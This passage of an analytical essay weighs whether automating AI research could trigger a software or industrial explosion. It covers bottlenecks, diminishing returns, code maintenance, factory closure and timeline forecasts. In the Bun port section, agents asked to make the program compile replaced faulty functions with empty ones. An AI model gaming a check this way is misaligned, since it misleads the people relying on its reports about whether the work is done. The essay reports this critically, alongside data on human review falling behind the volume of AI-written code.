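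Small experiments can also fail to reveal improvements that only help at large scale. According to the estimates in the previous section's table, pretraining efficiency has risen much faster for the largest models than for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case in which capability is min(A, T) × T, the smaller of algorithm quality (A) and training compute (T), multiplied by training compute. If A and T are both 100, capability is 10,000. Doubling A alone leaves it at 10,000, while doubling both raises it to 40,000. But they also suggest that researchers may have found methods suited to large models because their companies kept building larger models. With a fixed supply of compute, researchers might look for different methods and find them.

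Another reply is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. A laboratory that halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability can run twice as many experiments with such models. This reply has the best evidence behind it, because researchers have measured such efficiency gains for years. But the same gains also make the largest models more capable, and the laboratory can run no more experiments with those models than before. The savings therefore help only as long as researchers can learn what they need to know about stronger models from weaker ones.

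The Forethought author put the chance of a large software explosion despite these limits at 10 to 40 percent. He defined it as a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in less than a year without more hardware, which equals about five years of progress at the recent pace. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulated AI progress with constant compute. It concluded that progress averaged over one year could easily be more than three times as fast as today and might be more than ten times as fast, but would not reach 30 times without a major change in how AI works.

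### The length of a training run

Even a laboratory with plenty of compute has to wait for its models to finish training. Eth and Davidson (2025) consider months-long training runs and limited compute for experiments the two major obstacles to a software explosion. They think developers could gradually shorten training runs as algorithms become more efficient.

There is good evidence that training runs can get shorter if the target performance stays the same. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. The same reduction would shorten a three-month run to about three hours on the same computers.

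Laboratories want each model to be better than the last, so they have to divide any gain in training efficiency between training faster and training a more capable model. Suppose a laboratory trains its models for three months and training becomes four times as efficient. It can reproduce its current model in a quarter of the time, train for three months with the benefit of four times the compute, or train for half as long with the benefit of twice the compute. Using any of the gain to save time makes the next model less capable than it could have been, which slows the research that model can do. Nobody has shown that a laboratory could keep cutting its training time with each generation while its models went on improving just as fast.

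Post-training partly avoids the need for long training runs, because it improves an existing model without retraining it from scratch. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis which found that individual post-training methods often improved a model on particular tasks as much as five times the training compute would have. Most of the evidence is for gains in particular areas, so developers would probably still need long runs for broad improvements.

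AI has already shortened training a little. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that discovered improvements to algorithms in 2025 and cut the training time of language models by 1 percent, or about one day of a 90-day run.

### Trials in the physical world

Many other fields depend on processes that computers can't speed up. A wheat trial takes a growing season, and a surgeon who wants to know whether an artificial hip lasts ten years has to follow patients for ten years. This seriously limits the delegation scenario, which covers far more than AI research.

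*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* models research effort as C^0.7 × P^0.3, where C is cognitive labour and P is physical labour and equipment. The 0.7 comes from American data in which labour accounts for about 70 percent of research and development spending. If C grows a thousandfold and P stays constant, research effort grows about 126-fold.

This result is probably too high. The 70 percent includes the wages of people who handle samples and equipment, so the share of purely cognitive work must be lower. The formula also assumes an elasticity of exactly 1, which rules out any limit on research effort. With the same weights but the elasticity of 0.71 from manufacturing, research effort could grow at most about 20-fold without more physical work. That might still allow a century of progress in a decade, but only if further discoveries did not become much harder.

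Researchers can avoid some of the waiting by running many trials at once, stopping the hopeless ones early, or measuring something that changes sooner than the outcome they care about, such as wear on the hip after one year. Running a hundred trials in parallel produces more results per year, but the first result still takes a full season. An early measurement is useful only if someone has already checked that it predicts the later outcome.

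Simulations can replace some trials. They work best where scientists already know the underlying rules and can test the predictions against past results. Someone still has to check the physical product, as the A-Lab's mistaken predictions show.

### Judgement, and automating the slow part

Current agents' weak research judgement could also hold research back. If machines do all the experiments but people still decide which questions matter, the time people have for those decisions limits the pace. Poor judgement also wastes compute. A laboratory that finds one good idea in every 100 it tests needs ten times as many experiments as a laboratory that finds one in ten.

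AI may learn to do the slow part of research too. In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, better AI reduces the share of research tasks that only people can do. If that share falls from 10 percent of the original working time to 5 percent and then to 2.5 percent, the greatest possible speed-up rises from 10 times to 20 and then to 40. But the model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so we can't use it to judge whether research would speed up or be limited by compute instead.

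There is some evidence that AI's judgement is improving. Anthropic compared its models with human researchers on decisions that came up in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025. They also cite a 2025 study by Chenglei Si and colleagues, involving more than 100 researchers, in which AI-generated research ideas got high ratings relative to human ones.

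But a good rating doesn't show that an idea will work, and Anthropic tested its own product. Choosing the next step in a project is also easier than deciding which projects deserve a year's work. Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, found weaknesses in both judgement and execution when AI systems attempted research by themselves. Even if the human share of the work keeps shrinking for years, the few decisions left to people could still set the pace of research.

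### When ideas get harder to find

Diminishing returns are a separate problem from bottlenecks, which keep researchers waiting. Even researchers who never have to wait make slower progress as the remaining discoveries get harder. More compute or shorter training runs would relieve a bottleneck without making those discoveries any easier.

The best-known study is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. Cunningham and colleagues take from it their finding that agriculture and chip making need ever more research. They also cite similar results for software and AI algorithms, so AI research doesn't seem to be exempt.

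The estimates of r already allow for ideas getting harder to find, so that difficulty alone doesn't settle whether automated research would accelerate. But those estimates can't be used to predict how long the improvements will last. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis of many families of algorithms over several decades. On very large datasets, close to half of the families hardly became more efficient, while about a quarter doubled their efficiency in less than a year on average. Language model training has been in the fast group, with its efficiency doubling roughly every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A family that has improved quickly can still reach its limit, and this is hard to predict from past growth. Agents working on a single problem already show diminishing returns, as Claude Fable 5 did in the NanoGPT contest.

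Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves gave a different reason to expect a slowdown, the "complexity brake", in a 2011 article that Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* discusses. They argued that the more scientists learn about a complicated natural system such as the brain, the more specialised knowledge they need to make the next advance, so their understanding grows more slowly.

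Allen used this idea to argue against Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity by 2045, according to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*. Human-level AI needs suitable software as well as fast computers. To get that software, developers must understand the brain in detail, find a way to duplicate it, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought science would have to accelerate massively to reach that detailed understanding by 2045, since researchers had barely begun.

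Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied that people can scan, model and simulate systems they don't understand. AI's progress since then supports the general point, although brain scanning had little to do with it. Developers built today's language models without being able to read most of what the networks have learned. Slow progress in brain science has therefore not stopped AI from advancing. Allen's brake could still slow AI research if the models become so complicated that each failure takes more and more work to diagnose.

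The philosopher David Thorstad combines several of these objections in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He criticises the claim that self-improving AI would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than an average person, arguing that its defenders have not supported their assumptions about growth. According to a *Summary* of the paper, he thinks such an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence and should be considered very unlikely until its defenders provide it. He points to diminishing returns in drug and agricultural research and to slowing progress in computer hardware. He adds that even a small decline in research productivity becomes large over many cycles of self-improvement.

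The arithmetic behind that last point is sound, but growth in research capacity compounds too. If each unit of research achieves 5 percent less every cycle, it achieves about 8 percent as much after 50 cycles. If the machines' research capacity meanwhile grows by 10 percent per cycle, it becomes 117 times as large, and the laboratory makes progress nine times as fast as at the start. If productivity falls by 10 percent per cycle instead, the laboratory ends up at about 60 percent of its original pace. Thorstad's argument shows that defenders of the hypothesis need to measure both rates, but it doesn't show that falling productivity will outweigh growing capacity.

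Thorstad also argues that a single bottleneck would stop an intelligence explosion, since no algorithm can run faster than its slowest component. This is right if the slow component can't be improved and every cycle depends on it. Even then, the bottleneck only limits how much research speeds up, as in the 100-day project.

Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions. *Rebooting the Singularity*, a reply to recent philosophical critics, defines the singularity hypothesis as the claim that a period of rapid technological progress will follow once AI systems can contribute to AI research. By that definition, a permanent ninefold speed-up would count as a singularity even if no machine ever became orders of magnitude more intelligent than a person.

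## Can machines also maintain and build the technology?

Every invention that stays in use adds to the upkeep. If people have to do this work, it can eventually take up all their time, no matter how much of the research is done by machines.

Suppose a company has 1,000 engineers, each of whom can maintain 50 modules, the separate parts that make up its software. Engineers who aren't needed for upkeep build new modules. At 25,000 modules, half the engineers are still free to build, but at 50,000 none are, and growth stops. If machines do a fraction a of the upkeep, N engineers who can each maintain m modules reach this limit at Nm/(1 − a) modules. If machines do 90 percent, the company's limit rises from 50,000 to 500,000 modules.

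If machines only help to build new modules, the company sooner reaches the same limit on how many it can maintain. Automating maintenance raises that limit but makes the company dependent on the machines. Maintaining 500,000 modules by hand would take 10,000 engineers, and the company has 1,000. If the machines became unavailable, 450,000 modules would go without maintenance, even if every engineer remembered how to do the work.

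The number of modules each engineer can maintain may also fall below 50. *SWE-CI* (2026), a test of how well AI agents maintain code, cites Lehman's laws, according to which software inevitably becomes more complex over time. If the added complexity meant each engineer could maintain only 40 modules, the original 50,000 would need 1,250 engineers, and the company would fall behind even if it had built nothing new.

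### More code and less human review

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer set engineers a target in June 2025 of using AI to double their monthly accepted code changes within a year. The data cover 196,212 changes by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when the company attributed about 90 percent of all changes to AI. Part of the increase had other causes, and the main estimate is that AI made each developer who used it about 1.5 times as productive by this measure.

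Human reviewers couldn't keep pace with the number of changes, which grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that a person commented on fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. These figures imply that the number of changes with a human comment still grew by about two thirds, but the number that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold.

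Quality did not suddenly collapse, although the share of changes that the company accepted fell from 91 to 85 percent. The share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. But these measures don't capture flaws that surface a year later, or whether the code has become harder to modify.

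The company's code grew from about 4 million to 6.5 million lines between 2024 and 2026, so there was much more to maintain. AI use raised output by 44 percent in repositories (separate collections of code) created since 2022, but by only 12 percent in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. Much of the upkeep is in old code. However, the newer repositories also use more modern technology, so age may not be the reason for the difference. He and colleagues regard the company as close to a best case, because it put no limit on spending for AI tools.

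The code that developers write for AI research shows a similar but less clear pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 public repositories from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80 percent of changes without traceable AI use throughout the period. The rate for changes with traceable AI use was typically about 8 percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removes this gap, which suggests that a few prolific people account for much of it. Among contributors who run fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30 percent. Their rate was already only about 50 percent in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so agents explain at most part of the difference.

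More code doesn't bring a proportionate increase in finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared the output of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, before and after they adopted AI tools. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: programs that complete a line of code, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone. A commit is a saved set of related edits, and a release is a version published for use.

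| What developers produced | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files edited | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5 times |
| Repositories worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Software development still requires people after the code is written. Demirer and his co-authors estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, far below 1, so extra code makes up for very little of the missing human work. In four large app marketplaces, they also found more new apps but no increase in how much people used them in the first three months. The new apps may be worse, or users may need longer to find them.

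Developers wrote about 13 times as many lines of code per release as before, which is worrying for upkeep. They probably deleted or replaced much of that code, but somebody has to maintain whatever remains. A company could therefore reach the limit of what it can maintain while having hardly any more useful software than before.

### Keeping a program working through many changes

Most tests of coding agents start each task from code that human developers wrote, but an agent that maintains a program for years has to work with its own earlier changes. In *SWE-Milestone*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with 98 development goals from the histories of seven open-source projects. The agents worked through each project's 9 to 23 goals in sequence, with each goal coming after those it depended on, and all their mistakes stayed in the code.

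The score for each goal combines recall and precision. Recall is the share of required new behaviour that works, and precision falls when a change breaks something that worked before. Suppose a goal requires ten failing tests to pass, and an agent fixes nine of them but breaks 30 of the thousands of tests that passed before. Its recall is 90 percent, but its precision is 25 percent, which brings the combined score down to 39 percent.

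The best agent did about that well on average. Agents scored over 80 percent when they started each goal from the developers' code, but at most 38 percent when they had to build on their own code. No model fully completed more than about 13 percent of the goals. Agents kept adding features at a steady rate, but broke old ones faster than they repaired them. The best model in the test, Claude Opus 4.6, dates from early 2026, and later models may do considerably better.

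An agent can make later work on software harder by writing convoluted code or by leaving bugs. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* by running the same agent on the same task twice, starting once from the developers' code and once from the agent's own. They used 100 series of three changes each, from 50 Python projects. Agents completed a later task without breaking any earlier tests in 33.6 percent of cases when they started from the developers' code, and in 19.6 percent when they started from their own.

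Nearly all of the difference came from inherited bugs. In two thirds of the cases, the agent's own code already failed earlier tests, and only 1.9 percent of those cases ended with everything working. When the code passed all earlier tests, agents did as well with it as with the developers' code. This is encouraging for automated upkeep, because a company can detect failing tests far more easily than bad design. A company could also show agents the tests and tell them to repair earlier failures, neither of which was done in this experiment.

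The experiment was too short to rule out slow decay. Each series had only three changes, and the developers' version of a typical change was only 17 lines long. The agents also ran on just two models. Code can deteriorate while still passing its tests, so *SlopCodeBench* (2026), in which agents repeatedly extend their own programs, also measures how bloated and disorganised the code becomes. It cites research showing that AI-written code is more complex per line than human code.

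Strict checks may let agents sustain much longer projects. *Persistent recursive worlds enable autonomous software evolution* (2026) describes Genesis, a system in which an agent works on one part of a program for a limited session. The agent's change enters the project only after automatic checks and a review by the agent that delegated the work. According to the paper, Genesis wrote a C compiler of 219,676 lines in 1,019 sessions over about five days. A compiler translates code into instructions that a computer can execute. This task favours agents because the C language has a detailed public standard that defines what a correct compiler must do. The project was also short, so it is weak evidence that agents could maintain software through ten years of changing requirements.

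### The Bun port

Bun is a widely used program that runs JavaScript, the main language of web pages, outside the browser. Its developers wrote it in Zig, a language that leaves much of the memory management to the programmer. As a result, Bun kept crashing or wasting memory, and the team kept fixing these bugs one at a time. The Rust language prevents many such mistakes because its compiler rejects the faulty code. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), Bun's creator describes using AI to translate all 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust.

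Sumner first spent about three hours discussing translation rules with Claude, then tried them on three files. For each file, one agent wrote the translation and two others, told to assume it was wrong, searched it for mistakes. Up to 64 agents worked at once. They then cleared about 16,000 compiler errors and worked through the failing tests until the whole test suite, which makes over a million checks, passed on six combinations of operating system and processor. The work took 11 days in May 2026 and would have cost about 165,000 dollars at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year, during which they couldn't have fixed bugs or closed security holes. He says the team would never have done that, so the agents made this kind of upkeep affordable.

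Sumner watched the agents for most of the 11 days and changed their instructions when something went wrong. When he asked them to get every part of the program to compile, they replaced functions that contained errors with empty ones. The finished translation also introduced 19 known faults that the tests had missed. In one, an agent had left in a temporary value that cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects exceeded the new limit. The team has fixed all 19, and the new version also fixes 128 older bugs.

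Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so his account also advertises his employer's product. Outside evidence supports part of it. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and concluded that the new Bun was running on millions of devices.

The port was an unusually well-defined job. The agents could compare every line with a working original, and they could run the tests as often as they liked, which the agents in the study by Pan and colleagues could not. Sumner also kept the translation close to the original so that his team would still understand it. Most upkeep has no working original to compare against. When a customer asks for a feature that conflicts with an old one, someone has to decide what the program should do before anyone can test it.

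### Closure

Software can be copied, tested and restored within minutes, but the computers it runs on need factories, electricity and repairs. Whether machines could provide all three depends on closure, the degree to which a production system can make and repair its own parts without outside labour or supplies.

NASA examined the problem in a 1980 summer study, published in 1982 as *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*. The participants designed a factory for the Moon that would grow from a 100-ton "seed" and build copies of itself. Robots would dig up lunar soil, refine it, cast parts and assemble them under a roof of solar cells. The report divides closure into three requirements. Matter closure means the factory can make every part it contains, energy closure means it can power all of the work, and information closure means it can direct the work without outside control.

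A system can also be partly closed. The report cites earlier studies of manufacturing in space suggesting that 90 to 96 percent closure was feasible for some kinds of production. The rest would come from Earth as "vitamins", light parts that are hard to make, such as microchips and precision instruments.

Even a small gap in closure can stop exponential growth. Suppose each factory in space copies itself once a year, and each 100-ton copy needs four tons of vitamins, the inputs that the factories can't produce themselves. In the tenth year, 512 factories would each build a copy, which would take 2,048 tons of vitamins. If Earth can send only 40 tons a year, the factories can add no more than ten copies a year, however fast they work. For factories on Earth, the scarce vitamin might be the labor of a few thousand technicians with a rare skill.

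### Chip factories, power and robots

In 2026, machines are nowhere near able to maintain and build industrial technology without people. Chip factories are among the most automated workplaces in the world. Vehicles on overhead rails carry silicon wafers between machines in an order set by software, but people still install, adjust and repair the machines and investigate faults in the chips. Only ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Each has over 100,000 parts, including mirrors from the German firm Zeiss. To make their own chips, robots would have to take over the work of all these suppliers as well as the factory's.

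Building power stations and data centres takes far more people than running them. Electricians, welders and crane operators work on sites where the ground, the weather and the layout keep changing. After construction, technicians replace failed servers and cooling pumps, and line crews repair the grid after storms. Making much of the equipment also takes skilled manual work in factories. For example, workers still wind the coils of the largest transformers mostly by hand.

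The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in operation in 2024, 9 percent more than a year earlier. At that rate, the number would double in about eight years. Most of these robots repeat a few movements, such as welding or stacking, in a place that engineers have arranged for them. Companies have been testing humanoid robots in car plants and warehouses, mostly to carry and sort things.

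Repair is much harder to automate, because faults differ and often lie in awkward places. A technician may have to reach behind a pipe, loosen a rusted bolt and feel whether a connector has clicked into place. Repair also allows fewer attempts than Sumner's agents had. They could run a test thousands of times and restore the old code after a mistake, but a robot that cracks a turbine's blades can't undo the damage.

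### An industrial explosion

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argue in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) that these limits could be overcome one after another once AI can do all mental work. They describe three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, for example by telling an untrained person step by step how to install a machine. They think this could increase physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the workers, and factories full of robots build more robots and factories. They estimate that such a system could copy itself about once a year with existing physical technology. In the third, extremely small machines copy themselves within days or weeks, as some living things do. They call these estimates very rough.

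The speed of the second stage depends mainly on how much work it takes to make a robot, including its share of the work on the mines, power stations and factories needed to produce it. The numbers below are only illustrative. They assume that a robot works 6,000 hours a year, that all robots do nothing except make more robots, and that a fifth of them wear out every year.

| Robot hours needed for one new robot | New robots per existing robot each year | Growth after replacing worn-out robots | Doubling time |
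|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 1 | 80% | 10 months |
| 12,000 | 0.5 | 30% | 2.3 years |
| 20,000 | 0.3 | 10% | 6.9 years |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 0% | never |

Upkeep makes the doubling time very sensitive to the work per robot. Between the first and third rows, the work per robot rises a little over threefold, but the doubling time becomes eight times as long. In the last row, the robots only replace themselves.

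Construction time causes a further delay. If the mines and factories had to be built first, so that every hour of work took two years to result in a finished robot, the doubling time in the first row would rise from ten months to just over two years. The robots could shorten this delay by working day and night and building factories from standard parts. But concrete still needs time to harden, and the first plant of a new design usually needs long adjustment before it runs well.

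Materials could be a tighter limit. A new mine often takes more than a decade to go from discovery of the ore to first production. A determined government could speed up the permits and finance, but exploration and digging also take time. Robots could also recycle scrap or use more common metals, but redesigning a motor around a different metal takes research and physical trials.

Energy is a serious constraint but probably not a decisive one. If a robot industry used 1 percent of the world's electricity and doubled every year, it would need all of today's supply in less than seven years, so it would have to build its own power stations. In a sunny place, a solar panel takes roughly a year to generate as much energy as was used to make it. If all of their output went into making more panels, the panels could double in about eight months, so energy alone does not rule out yearly doubling.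 But the panels would also need land, wiring and storage, and the energy used to make more panels could not be used to build robots.

The most serious objection to Forethought's estimate is that it assumes nearly complete closure, with almost no human work left in the process. Suppose each robot still takes 300 hours of human work, and a million people do that work for 1,800 hours a year. They can complete six million robots a year, so once production reaches that limit, the number of robots grows by a fixed amount each year instead of doubling. If engineers reduced the human work to 30 hours per robot, the limit would rise to 60 million a year, but it would still prevent continued doubling. Repair, where robots are weakest, would probably be among the last jobs to be automated.

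Davidson and Hadshar reasonably answer that their scenario starts with AI far better than today's. Such AI might quickly work out how to control robot hands, and millions of robots could share whatever one of them learned. Today's robotics is weak evidence against that. But nobody has yet demonstrated even a small factory that makes and repairs all of its own machines, so the yearly doubling is calculated from parts that have never worked together.

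### If physical work stays human

If construction could go only as fast as human workers could build, the forms of the scenario that need ever more hardware would fail. Infinite progress in finite time would be impossible, and so would Forethought's full-stack explosion, in which robots build the chip factories. An industrial explosion would stop at its first stage, once AI had made the available workers as productive as it could. That stage could still transform the economy, since a tenfold rise in output within a few years would be far faster than anything in the Industrial Revolution.

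A software explosion could still happen, because it uses computers that already exist. Technicians could keep maintaining today's data centres, and their workload depends on the number of machines, not on how clever the programs are. Research on better chip designs could also continue without robots, although people would have to build the factories to make the chips.

People could lose their understanding of technology even if they did every repair themselves. A technician at a power station might wear a headset through which an AI system tells her which panel to open, which part to replace and how far to tighten each screw. She could get the turbine running again without her or anyone else at the plant knowing why the part needed replacing. The same system could direct ten thousand technicians, who would do the physical work without the knowledge behind it. Software upkeep could pass beyond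 human capacity without any robots, as it does for the company with 500,000 modules.

The machines would still depend on people for physical work. Data centres would stop within months or years if nobody replaced their pumps, servers and transformers. Technicians could in principle refuse to do this work, but that would also stop the hospitals and water systems that ran on the same computers.

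## When do forecasters expect it?

Forecasters usually date the arrival of a particular kind of machine, such as one that can replace every programmer at an AI company, rather than the delegation scenario as a whole. Their dates run from 2027 to the next century. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists several other events that people mean by AI "timelines", including the first effects on the physical world and the point at which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Two people who agree about the technology can therefore give dates many years apart.

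The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, publishes some of the most detailed forecasts. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes an "Automated Coder", AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a "Superhuman AI Researcher". An AI company that had one would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. The same update also forecasts "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

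OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which is a target rather than a forecast. In October 2025, Altman called this an internal goal and said the company might completely fail to meet it, according to Večernji list's *Vodeći stručnjak za umjetnu inteligenciju produljio rok mogućeg uništenja čovječanstva*. In November 2026, OpenAI said it was "making strong progress" towards the goal, according to The Indian Express. OpenAI gave no probability on either occasion, so the target is little evidence of how likely it thinks success is.

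Larger groups have answered broader questions. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of prediction, and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The forecasting website Metaculus combines predictions from about 1,800 or more people on each of its two main questions about general AI. In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers, whose answers are reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024).

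| Event | What counts | Who forecast it, and when | Median or target | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated programmer | A company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for coding | AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) | Not clearly stated |
| Automated AI researcher | A company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
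| Automated AI researcher | A model that can advance deep learning and AI alignment | OpenAI, October 2025 | March 2028 (target) | None stated |
| Machines better than top experts | Better at virtually all tasks, and able to automate all white-collar work | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Machines better than most professionals | Better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | It arrives before 2100 |
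| "Weakly general" AI | One system passes a conversation test and two exams, and learns an old video game | Metaculus, July 2026 | August 2028 | None stated |
| General AI | One system passes a longer conversation test, exams and programming problems, and assembles a model car | Metaculus, July 2026 | October 2032 | None stated |
| Machines better at every task | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | AI Impacts, October 2023 | 2047 | Science continues without major disruption |
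| Automation of all jobs | For every occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply | AI Impacts, October 2023 | 2116 | Science continues without major disruption |

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts are more sceptical than the date of 2050 suggests, because that date applies only if most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. The median expert gave that an 80 percent chance. Together, the two answers imply a chance of about 40 percent by 2050.

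### Extrapolating from METR's time horizon

Many forecasters start from METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and defines each task's length as the average time taken by those who succeed. It then runs each model on the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. It measures how hard a task the model can do, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks several times faster than people.

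METR also reports the task length at which the curve crosses 80 percent. Naam gives this length as four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026.

The speed of the trend depends on which years are included. METR (2026) estimated in January that the 50 percent horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. To turn the trend into a date, a forecaster must also decide how long a horizon the event requires. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate was that an Automated Coder would need an 80 percent horizon of one year. He had previously assumed three years.

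One year of human work is about 2,000 hours, or 500 times four hours, so getting there from four hours takes about nine doublings. Nine doublings take three years at four months each, or five and a quarter years at seven months each. The lower row of the table starts instead from Naam's figure for actual work at OpenAI, where agents succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes. Reaching a year of work from there takes almost 13 doublings.

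| Horizon at 80 percent success | Reaches one year if it doubles every four months | Reaches one year if it doubles every seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours in April 2026, on METR's tasks | Spring 2029 | Summer 2031 |
| 16 minutes in October 2026, on OpenAI's own work | Early 2031 | Spring 2034 |

Requiring three years of work instead of one adds only about six months at the faster pace and eleven at the slower. The starting point and the doubling time affect the date more. Naam also found that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts, so even the latest date in the table may be too early. If the doubling time shortens as AI speeds up research, all four dates are too late.

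METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks that the best models failed. Only 31 of its 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, calculated from other test results that Mythos Preview should have a 50 percent horizon of about 40 hours, but METR's longest task took 30. Such a model would fail half the time only on tasks longer than any in the set, so a few tasks can change the estimate a lot. Even for the weaker Claude Opus 4.5, METR's estimate of 320 minutes had a range from 170 to 729, which covers about two doublings, or eight months of progress at the faster pace.

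*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published by METR in November, reports results from a new set of much longer and more open-ended tasks. The best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length is doubling every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, had measured about the same pace and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once training by trial and error used a sizable share of developers' compute. The November figure does not show that slowdown yet.

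The models did much worse on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An automated researcher would need this kind of judgement, so forecasters who extrapolate from tasks with checkable answers may expect one too early.

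### The case for 2027

The AI Futures Project has acknowledged that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. In August 2026, it therefore gave most weight to "coding uplift", which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at AI companies. The simplest version of this method assumes that the uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was 2, that the doubling time was five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponded to an uplift of 20. The uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. Kokotajlo based the growth rate partly on surveys in which Anthropic's staff estimated their own productivity, but he chose a slower rate than the surveys implied, partly in deference to other researchers who thought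 the growth was slower.

Lifland and his co-authors changed their forecasts after METR investigated Anthropic. They took the findings to mean that AI was making the company's progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. They all now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Lifland's median had been about 2030.

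They support the new date with several extrapolations. If AI's research judgement keeps improving at its recent rate, the date is July or September 2027, depending on how they treat uncertainty. The share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation points to late 2027, and staff-reported productivity points to mid-2028. Their full model gives February 2027 when they keep only the runs that match METR's estimate. But several of these methods use data from Anthropic, so an error in that data could shift all their dates the same way.

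METR thinks the overall speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but faster growth in staff and experiments could still have been.

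Mowshowitz accepts that forecast dates should move earlier but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50 percent. Unless there is a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one had arrived by the end of 2028. His caution seems justified, because although the METR report is good evidence that AI already speeds up research at one company, the speed-up would have to keep growing until machines could replace the best human researchers for the 2027 date to be right.

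### Why the medians are decades apart

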